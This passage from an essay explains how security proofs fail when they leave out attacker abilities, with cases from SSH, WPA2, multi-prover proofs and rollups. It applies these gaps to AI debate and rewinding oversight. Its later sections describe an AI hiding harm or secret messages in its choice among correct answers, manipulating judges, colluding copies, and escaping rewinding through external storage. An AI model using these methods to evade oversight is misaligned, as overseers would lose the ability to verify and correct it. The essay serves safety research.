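Each theorem in that table assumes the dishonest party has certain abilities, such as unlimited computing power. An attacker who can see or do something the theorem doesn't cover may succeed even though the theorem is true. Charlie succeeded this way against the Needham-Schroeder protocol because he had an account. Two widely used network protocols, SSH and WPA2, later failed similarly. In both cases, the proof left out an ability that anyone who controls a network connection normally has.

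### Reading SSH traffic piece by piece

SSH (Secure Shell), which administrators use to log in to remote computers, divides traffic into packets and encrypts each one. Bellare, Kohno and Namprempre (2002), in *Breaking and Provably Repairing the SSH Authenticated Encryption Scheme*, found the standard encryption method insecure, because an attacker with enough control over the network could tell which of two chosen messages someone had encrypted. They proposed small changes and proved that the changed versions keep messages secret and intact, even if the attacker can submit ciphertexts for decryption. In their model, each ciphertext arrives whole. Whatever is wrong with a ciphertext, the attacker sees the same error symbol, and he gets that symbol in reply to everything he sends afterwards, which represents a closed connection.

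Real SSH traffic arrives as a stream of bytes, so the server must work out where each packet ends. The first four bytes of a packet give its length, and SSH encrypts these too, to hide packet boundaries from eavesdroppers. The server therefore decrypts the first block, reads the length, waits for that much data, and only then checks the message authentication code (MAC) that would reveal tampering.

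Albrecht, Paterson and Watson (2009), in *Plaintext Recovery Attacks Against SSH*, used that wait to read encrypted data. In cipher block chaining (CBC), the usual mode in SSH at the time, the server recovers each plaintext block by decrypting the ciphertext block and combining the result with the previous ciphertext block by exclusive-or, written ⊕. Suppose the attacker wants to read the block c\*, which originally followed the block a. He sends c\* again as the first block of a new packet, just after some other block b. With D for decryption under the secret key,

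original plaintext = a ⊕ D(c\*)
new plaintext = b ⊕ D(c\*)

so the original plaintext equals the new plaintext ⊕ a ⊕ b. The attacker has seen a and b, so every bit he learns about the new plaintext gives him a bit of the original. The server treats the first 32 bits of the new plaintext as a packet length. The attacker now sends random blocks one at a time until the server reports a MAC failure. The amount of data he has sent reveals the length, and so 32 bits of the original message.

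This would always work against a server that accepted any length, though it would take about 2^27 blocks on average. OpenSSH, the dominant implementation, first checked that the length was between 5 and 2^18 bytes, and then that the packet would fill a whole number of blocks. It reacted differently to each failure:

| What the attacker observes | What has happened | Bits recovered | Probability |
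|---|---|---|---|
| An immediate error message | The length is out of range | Almost nothing | Nearly 1 |
| The connection closes with no message | The length is in range but doesn't fit whole blocks | 14 | About 2^-14 |
| The server waits, then reports a MAC failure | The length passed both checks | 32 | About 2^-18 |

Those chances are one in 16,384 and one in 262,144, and each attempt ends the connection. But a program that reconnects automatically may send the same password in the same position every time. An attacker who carefully chose when to attack could then recover 32 bits of it with at most 16,400 connections (2^14 + 2^4). Albrecht and his co-authors reliably recovered 32 bits from an OpenSSH server altered so that about a quarter of lengths passed the first check. On an unaltered server they recovered 14 bits several times, but never 32 in the time they had.

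OpenSSH was running the standard version of SSH, which Bellare and his co-authors had not proved secure, but Albrecht and colleagues showed that the same technique would work against one of the proven versions, SSH-$NPC, if someone added it to OpenSSH in the obvious way. The attacker could then win, with certainty, the game that the theorem uses to define security. He chooses two messages, one with a block that begins with an impossible packet length and one with a block that begins with a valid length. When he receives the encryption of one of them, he sends the encrypted block back as the start of a new packet. If the connection closes, it was the first message, and if the server waits for more data, it was the second. This meets the test for a missing ability, because the theorem about SSH-$NPC becomes false once the model allows an attacker to deliver data in pieces and watch what happens.

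The MAC worked throughout. Whenever a forged packet reached the MAC check, the server detected it and closed the connection, but the timing of that detection gave the attacker the information he wanted.

### Extending the SSH model

Another proven version, SSH-CTR, uses counter mode, in which the cipher generates a stream of bits to combine with the message. It appeared to resist the attack, but the 2002 proof could not establish this because its model had no such attack in it. Paterson and Watson (2010), in *Plaintext-Dependent Decryption*, wrote a new model in which the attacker can send fragments of any size, the server stores them until it has enough, and length, MAC and padding failures produce different errors. They proved that for up to 2^32 encrypted messages and 2^32 packets submitted for decryption, the attacker's advantage over guessing is at most

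2 × (advantage in forging a MAC) + 2 × (advantage in telling the cipher from a random function) + 4 × (advantage in telling the MAC from a random function).

They acknowledge that their result is specific to OpenSSH, because their model includes its length checks. A programmer who writes different checks can't rely on their result.

In *A Surfeit of SSH Cipher Suites*, Albrecht, Degabriele and colleagues (2016) extended this line of work to three newer methods of encrypting SSH packets and proved that these methods protect secrecy and integrity when data arrives in fragments. They also found that OpenSSH's repair of CBC mode had left a timing difference that allowed a related attack. Their scan in late 2015 found 130,980 OpenSSH servers that were probably still vulnerable to the original attack.

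Two of those three newer methods were later broken through another gap in the model. Each side of an SSH connection counts packets and includes the count in the MAC, so that if an attacker deletes a packet, the counts no longer match and the next check fails. The 2016 proofs assumed that both counts are zero when encryption begins. In fact they are zero when the connection opens, and they keep rising during the unencrypted handshake, when an attacker can insert packets. Bäumer, Brinkmann and Schwenk (2023), in *Terrapin Attack*, used this to delete encrypted messages undetected:

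| Event | Server's count of packets sent | Client's count of packets received |
|---|---|---|
| Handshake so far | 2 | 2 |
| Attacker inserts a message that the client ignores | 2 | 3 |
| Server announces that encryption begins | 3 | 4 |
| Server sends its first encrypted message, which the attacker deletes | 4 | 4 |

The server numbers its second encrypted message 4, and the client expects 4, so the check succeeds. The deleted message can be the one in which the server lists its optional features. Deleting it lets an attacker turn off a defence that makes it harder to work out what someone types from the timing of their keystrokes. Bäumer and colleagues found that 71.6% of SSH servers on the internet supported a vulnerable method.

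Schwenk, Bäumer and Brinkmann (2026), in *Formally Modeling the Terrapin Attack on SSH*, added the missing ability to the model by letting the attacker set the counts, then varied how much he knows about the messages. AES-GCM, the third of the newer methods, is secure even if he can choose the messages himself. Counter mode as originally used in SSH, which Paterson and Watson had proved secure, is secure if he sees only ciphertexts but not if he also knows the plaintexts. Both times, researchers added an ability to the SSH model after somebody had used it in an attack.

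### Reinstalling a WPA2 key

When a phone joins a protected Wi-Fi network, it and the access point already share a master key, which on a home network comes from the password. Under WPA2 they use a four-way handshake to agree on a fresh session key:

```
1.  access point → phone :  a random number
2.  phone → access point :  another random number
3.  access point → phone :  the key for broadcast traffic
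4.  phone → access point :  confirmation
```

After the second message, both sides can compute the session key from the master key and the two random numbers. After sending the fourth, the phone installs the session key and begins to encrypt data, starting its packet count from the beginning. In 2005 researchers proved that the session key stays secret and that the phone and access point correctly identify each other. Another proof showed that CCMP, the protocol that encrypts the data, is secure as long as no packet number repeats under the same key.

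In 2017 Vanhoef and Piessens found that an attacker can make a phone reuse packet numbers. Because radio messages often get lost, the access point sends message 3 again if it doesn't receive message 4. A phone that follows the standard accepts the repeat, installs the same key again, and resets its packet numbers. To cause this, the attacker gets between the phone and the access point by imitating the access point on another radio channel, then blocks message 4 and lets the repeated message 3 through. The phone then encrypts new packets with numbers it has already used. In CCMP the key and the packet number determine a stream of bits, which the phone combines with the packet's contents by exclusive-or. If two packets use the same stream, combining their ciphertexts the same way cancels the stream and leaves the exclusive-or of their contents. An attacker who knows or can guess the contents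 of one packet can then read the other.

If the network uses CCMP, the attacker can decrypt and replay packets but can't forge them. He can also forge them if it uses TKIP or GCMP, two other Wi-Fi encryption protocols. Some versions of Linux and Android installed an all-zero key, apparently because the standard suggests clearing the key from memory after its first use. Windows and iOS 10 violated the standard by ignoring repeats of message 3. This protected them from this attack, but not from a similar one on the handshake that updates the broadcast key.

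*Key Reinstallation Attacks* points out that the attack doesn't contradict the 2005 proof. The attacker never learns the session key and can't impersonate either side in a handshake, and the proof didn't model when a party should install the key. The handshake theorem therefore stays true even if the attacker can trigger reinstallation. The encryption theorem's guarantee fails, because its condition on packet numbers no longer holds. The attack uses an ability that the encryption proof left out, but it is also a failure of composition, since each proof covered its own part of the system and neither covered the step between them.

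### What a debater's message can do to a judge

In the oversight theorems, the attacker also has only a narrow channel to everyone else. In Irving's theorem, the debaters' statements go to an algorithm, H, and can change only its verdict. But a human judge who reads them may also come to like or fear a debater, form opinions on other subjects, or do something a debater suggests.

Manipulation here means influencing a judge with methods that work equally well for true and false claims, such as flattery, false urgency, or a confident tone. It differs from the predictable errors any human judge makes, because a manipulator changes how the judge decides during the debate. Suppose Alice's first statement persuades the judge that anyone who questions technical details is stalling. Bob then points to the exact step where her argument fails, and the judge counts it against him. One could still describe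 this judge as a function from statements to verdicts, but that function would differ from the theorem's H, and Bob might have no reply that would win with this judge.

SSH had a similar weakness. The server used the first four bytes of a packet to decide how to treat the rest before checking that those bytes were genuine. A judge who lets an opening statement determine how to read the rest of a debate also relies on something nobody has checked.

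Doubly-efficient debate gives a manipulator fewer chances to mislead people, because they answer questions about only one disputed step. However, the theorem treats human judgement as an oracle, so whatever people answer counts as correct by definition. In the version where Alice devises the plan herself, she could word a step so that most people misjudge it. The protocol would accurately report what people think of the step, and the theorem would hold, but the answer to the original question could still be wrong.

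### Hiding harm in the choice between correct answers

A dishonest system can also do harm without misleading the judge about the question. Most useful tasks have many acceptable answers, and the system chooses which one to give. *Unexploitable search* (Pfau and Irving, 2025) considers a researcher who asks an AI system which experiments to run first. The system could give sound advice while consistently leaving out problems that the researcher has overlooked. A system that writes code could choose a correct program that makes a later attack easier, or use its choice of wording to pass on a hidden message. If 1,024 answers are equally good, choosing one can convey 10 bits, and 100 such tasks can convey 1,000 bits.

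Pfau and Irving describe this as a system that scores nearly as well as it can on the reward people measure, while also pursuing a second, secret reward or encoding information in its answers. They think that limiting the hidden information would also limit the secret reward, since a choice that can carry little information can't do much for a hidden goal. The problem arises when people use debate to decide whether an essay, a plan or a program is acceptable, because the system can choose among many acceptable ones. It doesn't arise for the final answer to a yes-or-no question, where only one answer is correct. The theorem may guarantee that the judge accepts only correct programs, but it doesn't cover which correct program the system picks, so the user can be harmed even when the proved property holds, as happened with WPA2.

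The problem is hard to remedy by making the system choose at random. One could apply a random function that turns each answer into k bits and accept only answers whose bits are all zero, but only one answer in 2^k passes. A program hundreds of lines long may leave thousands of bits free in its spacing, comments and variable names, and no system could search that many candidates. Rewarding variety during training is also unreliable, because a system can easily produce variety by renaming variables while it keeps the same security hole.

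Pfau and Irving propose a game instead. Bob chooses a rule that labels some answers "evil", and Alice then gives an answer without seeing the rule. She wins if the rule doesn't label her answer evil. Otherwise, Bob wins only if he can produce an answer of similar quality that his rule accepts. If there are four equally good answers and computing power is unlimited, Bob does best by picking one at random and labelling the other three evil. If Alice favours any answer, Bob can exploit this by accepting only one that she rarely gives. Her best strategy is to give all four equally often, so she can't use her choice of answer to pursue a secret goal.

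Bob's labels are arbitrary, so the game doesn't directly steer Alice towards harmless answers. Pfau and Irving assume that near every harmful answer there is a harmless one with a similar score, and conclude that at least half of her answers will be harmless. A commenter objected that the game could make a well-behaved system harmful half the time, and saw no way to bring that figure close to zero. The reply was that harmful answers are in practice a small minority of the possible ones, and that the aim is mainly to stop the system from pursuing the same hidden goal across many tasks. The reply also conceded that a guarantee against even one harmful answer would need a very strong assumption, which probably fails for security holes in code.

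The game helps much less when one harmful answer is enough to do damage. Suppose the system answers 20 questions and each answer independently has a one-half chance of being harmful. A plan to sabotage research that needs all 20 answers to be harmful succeeds about once in a million attempts. But an attacker who needs only one harmful answer, such as a program with a security hole, almost certainly gets it.

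The commenter preferred to penalise answers that a human would be unlikely to give, by having people continue partly finished work and training the system to stay close to what they do. This directly discourages strange choices, but it needs people who can do the work, and it holds back systems that do the work better than people. Pfau and Irving suggest restricting Bob to rules that fit in a short prompt, so he can mention security holes but can't list arbitrary variable names. They don't know whether the game still works when both players have limited computing power. As a test, they suggest training a model to write vulnerable code, then checking whether the game returns it to the normal rate of vulnerabilities.

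### When an opponent can expose manipulation

Debate seems to have an answer to both problems, because Bob can tell the judge that Alice is flattering them or that her program contains a security hole. The same commenter on *Unexploitable search* accepted this for cases where the judge would recognise the problem once Bob pointed it out. For this to work, true accusations must succeed more often than false ones, even after training has taught Alice to avoid anything that looks suspicious. If the judge upholds 80% of true accusations and 30% of false ones, Bob has a reason to look for real problems and Alice has a reason to avoid them. Those incentives disappear if the judge upholds half of each.

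Some flaws are too subtle for a person to recognise even with the best possible explanation. Others are easy to create but hard to explain, so a system could produce a harmful program and nobody could find an argument that would convince a judge it was harmful.

Bob also needs to gain something by exposing Alice. In a debate about whether a program is correct, he wins only if the judge decides that it isn't. If Alice's program is correct but carries a hidden message, Bob can expose the message and still lose. The same applies if she answers truthfully while persuading the judge of something unrelated. The rules would have to let the judge decide against her for the message itself, and people would have to define that offence well enough for the judge to recognise it.

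An attack can also be exposed too late to prevent harm. SSH servers caught the forged packets, but by then the attacker had his information. If Alice's statement persuades the judge to open a file or distrust Bob, a rebuttal in the next round may not undo the effect. Debate could reduce this risk by letting Bob see each statement and object to it before it reaches the judge. That would help more against instructions and threats, which Bob can quote or describe, than against an argument that misleads only by omission.

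The hardest case is harm spread over several answers that are each acceptable alone. One program might leave a file readable, and another, written a month later, might send its contents elsewhere for a legitimate reason. Bob can expose the combination only if he has seen both programs, and the judge needs to see both to assess his accusation.

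## Parties assumed unable to communicate or remember

Some protocols are sound only if a prover can't remember earlier questions or can't talk to a second prover, although memory helps a debater expose harm spread over several answers. These restrictions are part of the adversary model, but unlike a limit on computing power, they depend on the equipment the prover runs on and who controls it.

### Questioning two provers separately

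To avoid depending on unproved claims that certain problems are hard, Ben-Or, Goldwasser and colleagues (1988) relied on physical separation in *Multi-Prover Interactive Proofs*. Two provers with unlimited computing power may agree on any strategy beforehand, but once the verifier starts asking questions, neither can message the other or see the other's conversation. Ben-Or and his co-authors compare the verifier to an interrogator who checks the joint alibi of two suspects in separate rooms.

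A puzzle shows what the verifier gains by questioning two provers who can't communicate. Suppose the provers claim to have filled a 3×3 grid with 0s and 1s so that every row contains an even number of 1s and every column an odd number. No such grid exists, because the rows would make the total number of 1s even and the columns would make it odd. If the verifier asks only Alice for a single row or column, she can always invent three digits that fit. So the verifier also asks Bob for one cell of that row or column, chosen at random, and checks that his digit matches hers. Bob doesn't know whether Alice is filling in his cell's row or its column. There are 18 possible pairs of questions, and any plan the provers make fails on at least one of them, so they pass a round with probability at most 17/18. The probability that they pass 100 rounds in a row is at most about 0.3%.

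Separating the provers makes the verifier much more powerful. A single prover can convince a polynomial-time verifier of the answer to any problem in PSPACE. Babai, Fortnow and Lund proved that two isolated provers can do so for any problem in NEXP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time.

### Winning without sending a message

Two provers, Alice and Bob, who can't communicate may still each hold one of a pair of entangled particles. When they measure the particles, each gets a random result, but the two results can be more strongly correlated than any advance agreement allows. The simplest example is the CHSH (Clauser-Horne-Shimony-Holt) game. A referee sends a random bit s to Alice and another, t, to Bob, and each answers with one bit. They win if their answers differ when s and t are both 1 and match otherwise.

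Without entanglement, Alice's answer depends only on s, so call it a₀ or a₁, and Bob's is b₀ or b₁. To win every time they would need

a₀ ⊕ b₀ = 0
a₀ ⊕ b₁ = 0
a₁ ⊕ b₀ = 0
a₁ ⊕ b₁ = 1.

Each answer appears twice on the left, so the left-hand sides combine to 0, while the right-hand sides combine to 1. At least one line must be false, so the players win at most 75% of the time. They can reach 75% by always answering 0. Tossing coins together in advance doesn't help, since the players would only be using them to choose between plans of this kind.

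*Consequences and Limits of Nonlocal Strategies* (Cleve, Høyer and colleagues, 2010; first presented in 2004) describes how entangled players do better. Alice measures her particle at an angle of 0° if s is 0 and 45° if s is 1. Bob measures his at 22.5° if t is 0 and −22.5° if t is 1. The probability that their results match is cos² of the difference between the two angles.

| s, t | Answers must | Difference between angles | Chance of winning |
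|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | match | 22.5° | cos² 22.5° = 85.4% |
| 0, 1 | match | 22.5° | cos² 22.5° = 85.4% |
| 1, 0 | match | 22.5° | cos² 22.5° = 85.4% |
| 1, 1 | differ | 67.5° | sin² 67.5° = 85.4% |

No message passes between them. Alice's result is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whichever angle Bob chooses, so she learns nothing about t.

Provers who share two pairs of entangled particles can pass the grid test every time. Cleve and colleagues used this to break a natural two-prover proof for 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of values makes every clause in a list true. Each clause has a form like "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". The verifier asks Alice for the values of the three variables in one clause and asks Bob for the value of one of them. Four clauses can express each of the grid's six conditions, which gives 24 clauses that can't all be true. Provers without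 entanglement fail on at least one of the 72 possible pairs of questions, but entangled provers always pass, so repeating the test never exposes their false claim that the clauses can all be true.

The same strategy defeats a more general check. In *On the Power of Multi-Prover Interactive Protocols*, Fortnow, Rompel and Sipser had a verifier ask one prover several questions, then ask the other prover one of them, chosen at random. If the first prover adapts an answer to the rest of its questions, the second prover's answer will sometimes disagree. The proof about NEXP uses this check, so it doesn't cover entangled provers. Entanglement is a clear case of an ability missing from the model. Cleve and colleagues note that most of the work on these protocols dates from before the mid-1990s, when few computer scientists knew about quantum information, and that it usually ruled out entanglement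 implicitly.

Later protocols took entanglement into account. *Polynomial-Space Approximation of No-Signaling Provers* (2009) cites a result that every problem in PSPACE has a two-prover system that stays sound however much entanglement dishonest provers share, although a single run may have only a small chance of catching them.

Language models on ordinary computers have no entangled particles. But a verifier who had cut every cable between the provers would still have been deceived, because the proofs required each prover's answer to depend only on its own question and a plan made in advance, and blocking messages does not guarantee that.

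### Resetting a smart card

A party may also need protection from anyone who could return it to an earlier state and question it again. Zero-knowledge proofs, which convince a verifier that a claim is true and reveal nothing else, often depend on this. A smart card can use one to show that it holds a secret number s. The card's public key consists of a large number N and the square u = s² mod N, meaning the remainder when s² is divided by N. Finding s from these is believed to be infeasible if N is the product of two large primes. The protocol has three steps:

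1. The card picks a random number r and sends y = r² mod N.
2. The verifier sends a random bit c.
3. The card replies with r if c is 0, and with r × s mod N if c is 1.

The verifier squares the reply and compares it with y or with y × u. An impostor can prepare a good reply to either value of c but not to both, so he fails half the time. The real card gives only one of the two replies, and neither reveals s on its own.

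*Identification Protocols Secure against Reset Attacks* (Bellare, Fischlin and colleagues, 2001) shows how an attacker who can reset the card can learn s. He sends 0 and receives r. He then returns the card to the moment just after it sent y, sends 1, and receives r × s. Dividing the second reply by the first gives him s. For example, if N is 77, s is 10 and r is 5, the replies are 5 and 50, and 50 / 5 = 10.

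The attack works on every identification protocol of this type. Cryptographers say that a prover "knows" a secret if an algorithm that may reset the prover can extract the secret from it. An attacker who can reset a real card can run that algorithm to extract its secret. He may be able to reset the card by disconnecting its power, or by crashing it so that it resumes from an old state.

Canetti, Goldreich and colleagues (2000), in *Resettable Zero-Knowledge*, had already observed that none of the zero-knowledge protocols then known survived such resets. They built new ones that do, even if the verifier restarts the prover many times and forces it to reuse the same random numbers. For identification, Bellare and colleagues found simpler repairs. In one, the verifier chooses a document and the card signs it with a method that needs neither randomness nor memory. An attacker who resets this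 card gains nothing he couldn't get by asking for another signature.

Resets can also damage soundness if the prover controls them. Suppose the colour-blind verifier holds two red balls, and the prover can return her to an earlier moment with the same coin toss. He says she swapped the balls, and if he learns he was wrong, he resets her and gives the other answer, so he passes all 20 rounds. Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2001), in *Resettably-Sound Zero-Knowledge and its Applications*, constructed protocols that resist this attack, assuming certain hash functions are secure. An AI judge with fixed weights and a fixed random seed would be just as vulnerable if a prover could keep retrying the same question.

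### Rewinding an AI prover

Developers can save the state of an AI model and restore it later, so a verifier can reset a prover between questions. For the grid, she could ask a single prover for a row, restore it to its state before the question, and ask it for one cell. The restored prover has no record of the row question, so it is in the same position as Bob. In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) call this a rewindable interactive proof and show that any proof that uses several isolated provers also works with one rewound prover, with the same soundness.

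In their main protocol the prover computes long strings that encode a record of its work, and the verifier reads a few symbols of each. If she simply asked for the symbols one by one, a dishonest prover could invent each to fit the questions so far. Instead, before every request, she restores the prover to its state just after it computed the string. Let P be the prover's rule for replying, and let ρ₁, …, ρⱼ₋₁ be the messages she sent before the prover computed string j. Her request for position q then gets the reply

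sⱼ(q) = P(ρ₁, …, ρⱼ₋₁, q).

This formula doesn't include the verifier's other requests. So a dishonest prover's replies are always symbols of one string that was already fixed when she chose where to look. The prover can succeed no more often than one who has to write out the whole string and hand it over, and the soundness theorem for that kind of proof limits how often such a prover succeeds.

Using a second prover to enforce consistency gives a weaker guarantee than rewinding. Suppose the underlying proof accepts a false claim with probability at most 1/3, and the verifier reads 100 symbols. Rewinding leaves the bound at 1/3. Using a second prover raises it to 1 − (1 − 1/3)/100, or about 99.3%. The verifier would need about 165 repetitions to bring it back down to 1/3.

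The protocol requires the computation to be robust, meaning that changing a small share of the oracle's answers doesn't change the result. To get a false result accepted, a prover must misreport more than that share, and the verifier can catch this by checking a random sample of the reported answers against the oracle. The protocol needs no cryptography and, unlike debate, no honest prover.

Guan and colleagues tested how many checks the protocol needs on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Their oracle was a classifier that guesses the digit from six pixels of an image, and it is correct for 59.4% of random choices of pixels. The computation ran the classifier on many such choices from one image and reported whether most of the guesses were a given digit. To change the result, a liar had to misreport about 30% of the answers, so a single random check would miss the lie about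 70% of the time. The probability that 80 checks all miss it is 0.7⁸⁰, which is less than 2^-41. About 80 checks are therefore enough to keep the probability that the whole protocol accepts a false result below 2^-40, or about one in a trillion.

| Median cost | 2^8 views | 2^26 views |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle queries without the protocol | 256 | 67,108,864 |
| Verifier's oracle queries | 76 | 80 |
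| Verifier's time, compared with doing the computation directly | 6,976 times | 0.12 times |
| Prover's time, compared with doing the computation directly | 4,809 times | 59 times |

At every size in between, the verifier made a median of 74 to 80 queries. She saved time only above about seven million views, because looking up a stored classifier answer takes almost no time. If each answer came from a person or a large model, she would save time with far fewer views.

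The experiment measured the resources the protocol uses, with only honest provers. Guan and colleagues chose images on which the vote was fairly one-sided, and they point out that the verifier could have estimated a simple majority without a prover by sampling about as many views herself. The protocol becomes useful when a computation does something more complicated with the answers than take a majority. They also didn't count the work of saving and restoring the prover, although a large model's state takes time to copy and the protocol restores it before every request.

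Their most important warning is that soundness fails if a dishonest prover has external storage that the verifier doesn't rewind. In the grid test, the prover could write its answer for the row in a file, read the file after the reset, and give a matching cell. It would then pass every time, just as entangled provers do. An AI agent with access to a file system, a database or an outside service could store its answer there. It could even infer from a clock that the verifier had asked something in the meantime. In August 2026 METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, found that supposedly isolated AI agents had communicated with one another.

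### Debaters that are copies of one model

Some versions of debate also need isolated copies of a debater. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes debates in which Bob can cross-examine a copy of Alice from an earlier point in the debate. If Alice uses a word in one sense and later relies on another, Bob can ask the earlier copy what the word meant. That copy hasn't seen the later argument, so it can't tell which definition would help her unless the copies can communicate.

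Doubly-efficient debate has a similar weak point. In the version in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026), independent copies of the debaters supply the two numbers that determine the random result of each step. Suppose Alice correctly says that a result has a probability of 1%. If her copy can see that the other number is 0.7, it can supply 0.305. The sum is 1.005, and dropping the whole part leaves 0.005. This is below 0.01, so the unlikely result occurs. Ten such results in a row should happen once in 10^20 debates, but Alice can produce them every time. Bob has nothing to dispute, because every probability she stated was correct.

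Alice and Bob may be copies of one model. Irving and colleagues proposed training debaters by self-play, with the same weights on both sides. Shared weights would not invalidate a two-prover proof, because the theorem already allows the provers to agree on any plan beforehand, and shared weights amount to such a plan. The debate theorems, however, assume that one debater argues honestly against the other. If the model has learned to ignore a certain kind of flaw, Alice can include one in her argument and Bob won't point it out, even if the two never communicate.

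Bob may also stay silent because he misses the same flaws. Suppose a model misses one flaw in ten. Two models that make independent mistakes would both miss one in a hundred, but two copies of one model might both miss nearly one in ten. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) reports that some debaters copied each other's arguments almost word for word instead of checking them independently.

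Irving and colleagues rely on opposed rewards to prevent deliberate collusion. If the judge's verdict gives Alice r and Bob 1 − r, any deal that raises one debater's reward lowers the other's by the same amount, so no deal can benefit both. They extend this argument to debaters who remember earlier debates. In many repeated games, players can use memory to reward each other for cooperating, but in a repeated zero-sum game they do just as well by treating each round separately. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) warns that without zero-sum rewards, debaters have reasons to collaborate, which may reduce accuracy.

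The best evidence that opposing rewards keep copies of a model working against each other comes from Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained one Gemini model to write solutions to mathematics problems as Alice and to criticise them as Bob, with a weaker model as the judge. Neither player could see the other's reasoning, and their rewards always added up to 1, apart from penalties for length and format. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic, and the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The main difficulty was one-sided competition rather than collusion. In early runs without a word limit, Bob won almost every debate by writing longer and longer critiques, because the judge favoured length.

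But on a mathematics problem, the model has little to gain apart from the reward. Suppose instead that the model has a secret aim, such as getting a program with a security hole approved. If Bob says nothing, Alice scores 1 and he scores 0. If he reports the hole, the scores are reversed. The total is 1 either way, so collusion does not lower the model's combined score. Training still discourages collusion, because silence gives Bob a low score and each update makes low-scoring behaviour less likely in his role. This works only if Bob sometimes reports the hole, because otherwise training has no better behaviour to reinforce.

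Alice can also signal in full view of the judge, for example by choosing between correct answers. In doubly-efficient debate, she can move each stated probability slightly up or down. Holland and colleagues show that the total leaked can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, even when each round reveals very little. Their remedy expands Bob's role as cross-examiner and tests for errors that persist over several rounds. This limits the leakage but relies partly on Bob, which is a problem if the overseer suspects him of colluding. The overseer could instead rewind Alice and do without Bob, provided that the computation is robust and Alice cannot store information that survives the rewind.

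## Honest parties assumed able to carry out their part

Most debate theorems guarantee a correct result only if the honest debater follows a particular strategy, and they assume that he can. The guarantee is of little use if the strategy requires him to find something he cannot find, or to spend money he can't raise. This is an unrealistic assumption, one of the five kinds of failure.

### A referee and two servers

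In *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers*, Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2011) considered a client who pays several cloud servers to run the same program and trusts none of them. The client acts as referee and gets the right answer as long as one server is honest. If two servers report different results, he finds the disputed step by repeated halving, as in the debates about PSPACE problems, comparing the servers' hashes of the program's state at each midpoint. For a program of 2^40 steps, about a trillion, 40 halvings leave a single step, which he carries out himself to learn who lied. The journal version, *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), describes a prototype that handled ordinary Windows programs on live cloud servers.

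*Refereed Learning* (2025) calls AI debate a closely related area of research. The honest server's task is easy because it has run the program and can look up the correct state each time the dispute is narrowed by half. Its only difficulty is the cost of taking part, which is small when a client has hired two servers but can become very large when anyone may join the dispute and the winner controls billions of dollars.

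### Delaying an honest challenger

An optimistic rollup processes transactions outside a blockchain such as Ethereum and posts only the results there. Participants called validators post claims about the results and back each claim with a stake, a deposit they forfeit if they are dishonest. The rollup accepts a claim if nobody successfully challenges it in time. When validators disagree, a program on Ethereum acts as the referee.

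Arbitrum, one of the largest rollups, began using a form of refereed delegation in 2020. According to *BoLD* (Alvarez, Arneson and colleagues, 2024), the main additions were a chess clock for each side and the assumption that an attacker can temporarily keep other people's moves off Ethereum. A party whose clock runs out loses, so each clock has to cover the longest blockage the designers expect, about a week, plus a few hours for the honest party's own moves. With clocks that long, an honest party wins every challenge it takes part in.

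An attacker with several identities can greatly delay that victory. He stakes one identity on a false claim and the others on the true one. The deployed protocol allowed each party only one challenge at a time, so he arranges for the false claim to face his other identities first. Each of them runs down the clock and then loses on purpose. *Fraud Proofs Are Broken*, an essay by a contributor to the competing rollup system Cartesi, says that a protocol of this type "doesn't reveal lies, it reveals liars". The referee can't take such a defeat as evidence against the true claim, so it can only remove the loser and let the next challenger try.

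The protocol guarantees that the honest validator eventually wins, but an attacker with N identities can delay the result for about 2N challenge periods at a cost of N stakes. With ten identities and a one-week challenge period, users can't withdraw money to Ethereum for about 20 weeks.

Running all the challenges at once would remove the queue but multiply the fees. If M honest validators each face N dishonest ones, they have to play out M × N challenges and pay a fee for every move. The protocol repays honest parties only after they win, so they need the money beforehand. Alvarez and his co-authors call an attempt to bankrupt the honest parties a resource exhaustion attack. In theory the protocol needed only one honest participant, but Offchain Labs, the company that develops Arbitrum, restricted validation to an approved group because of the threat of delay, as it explains in *Solutions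 to Delay Attacks on Rollups*.

### Arbitrum's response

BoLD, the replacement, has a validator post the root of a Merkle tree, a tree of hashes that commits the validator to every intermediate state, instead of a hash of the final state alone. Only one midpoint is then consistent with a given claim, so an accomplice who backs the true claim can't sabotage it with a false midpoint. Honest validators can build on correct moves by people they don't trust, and the true claim needs only one initial stake.

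All disputes run together. If C is the longest total time for which an attacker can block other people's moves, and D is the time honest parties need for their moves without interference, BoLD finishes within

2 × (C + D),

however many false claims the attacker posts. But the honest side has to answer all of those claims, so its fees can grow in proportion to their number. There is also a computing cost. Committing to every state of a computation with 2^55 steps would take too long, so BoLD narrows disputes in three levels, from coarse to fine, and requires further stakes as it goes. Alvarez and colleagues say that realistic settings can force attackers to spend ten times as much as the honest side.

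Cartesi's *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (2022) makes a different tradeoff, in which the honest side pays less but waits longer. Claims in its protocol also commit to the whole computation, but the protocol matches them in pairs and eliminates half of them each round. The table assumes the simplest version of each newer protocol, a one-week challenge period, and the longest blockage allowed.

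| Protocol | Delay with eight dishonest stakes | Cost to the honest side |
|---|---|---|
| Original Arbitrum, one challenge at a time | About 16 weeks | A separate stake for every honest validator |
| Cartesi's tournament | At least 5 weeks | Fees grow with the logarithm of the number of false claims |
| BoLD | 2 weeks | Fees grow in proportion to the number of false claims |

*Fraud Proofs Are Broken* argues that a tenfold advantage is too small. A successful attacker might take everything the rollup holds, while a successful defender gets none of it. If the attacker is willing to lose $1 billion, the defenders still need $100 million available. Raising the ratio makes it harder for ordinary people to take part. If $1,000 covers the computing and fees for one challenge, then with three levels a tenfold advantage requires a top stake of $1 million, and a hundredfold advantage requires $1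 billion. The essay comes from a competitor, Cartesi, but it is equally blunt about the slowness of Cartesi's own tournament.

*Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* (2025) reports that BoLD went live on Ethereum in February 2025, with about $10 billion of assets depending on it. An honest party may have to post around 60 transactions in one challenge. Arbitrum's *Overview of BoLD* says that anyone can now take part in validation. BoLD has removed the long delays, but an honest party still needs enough money to use it.

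### Challengers who could not make the winning move

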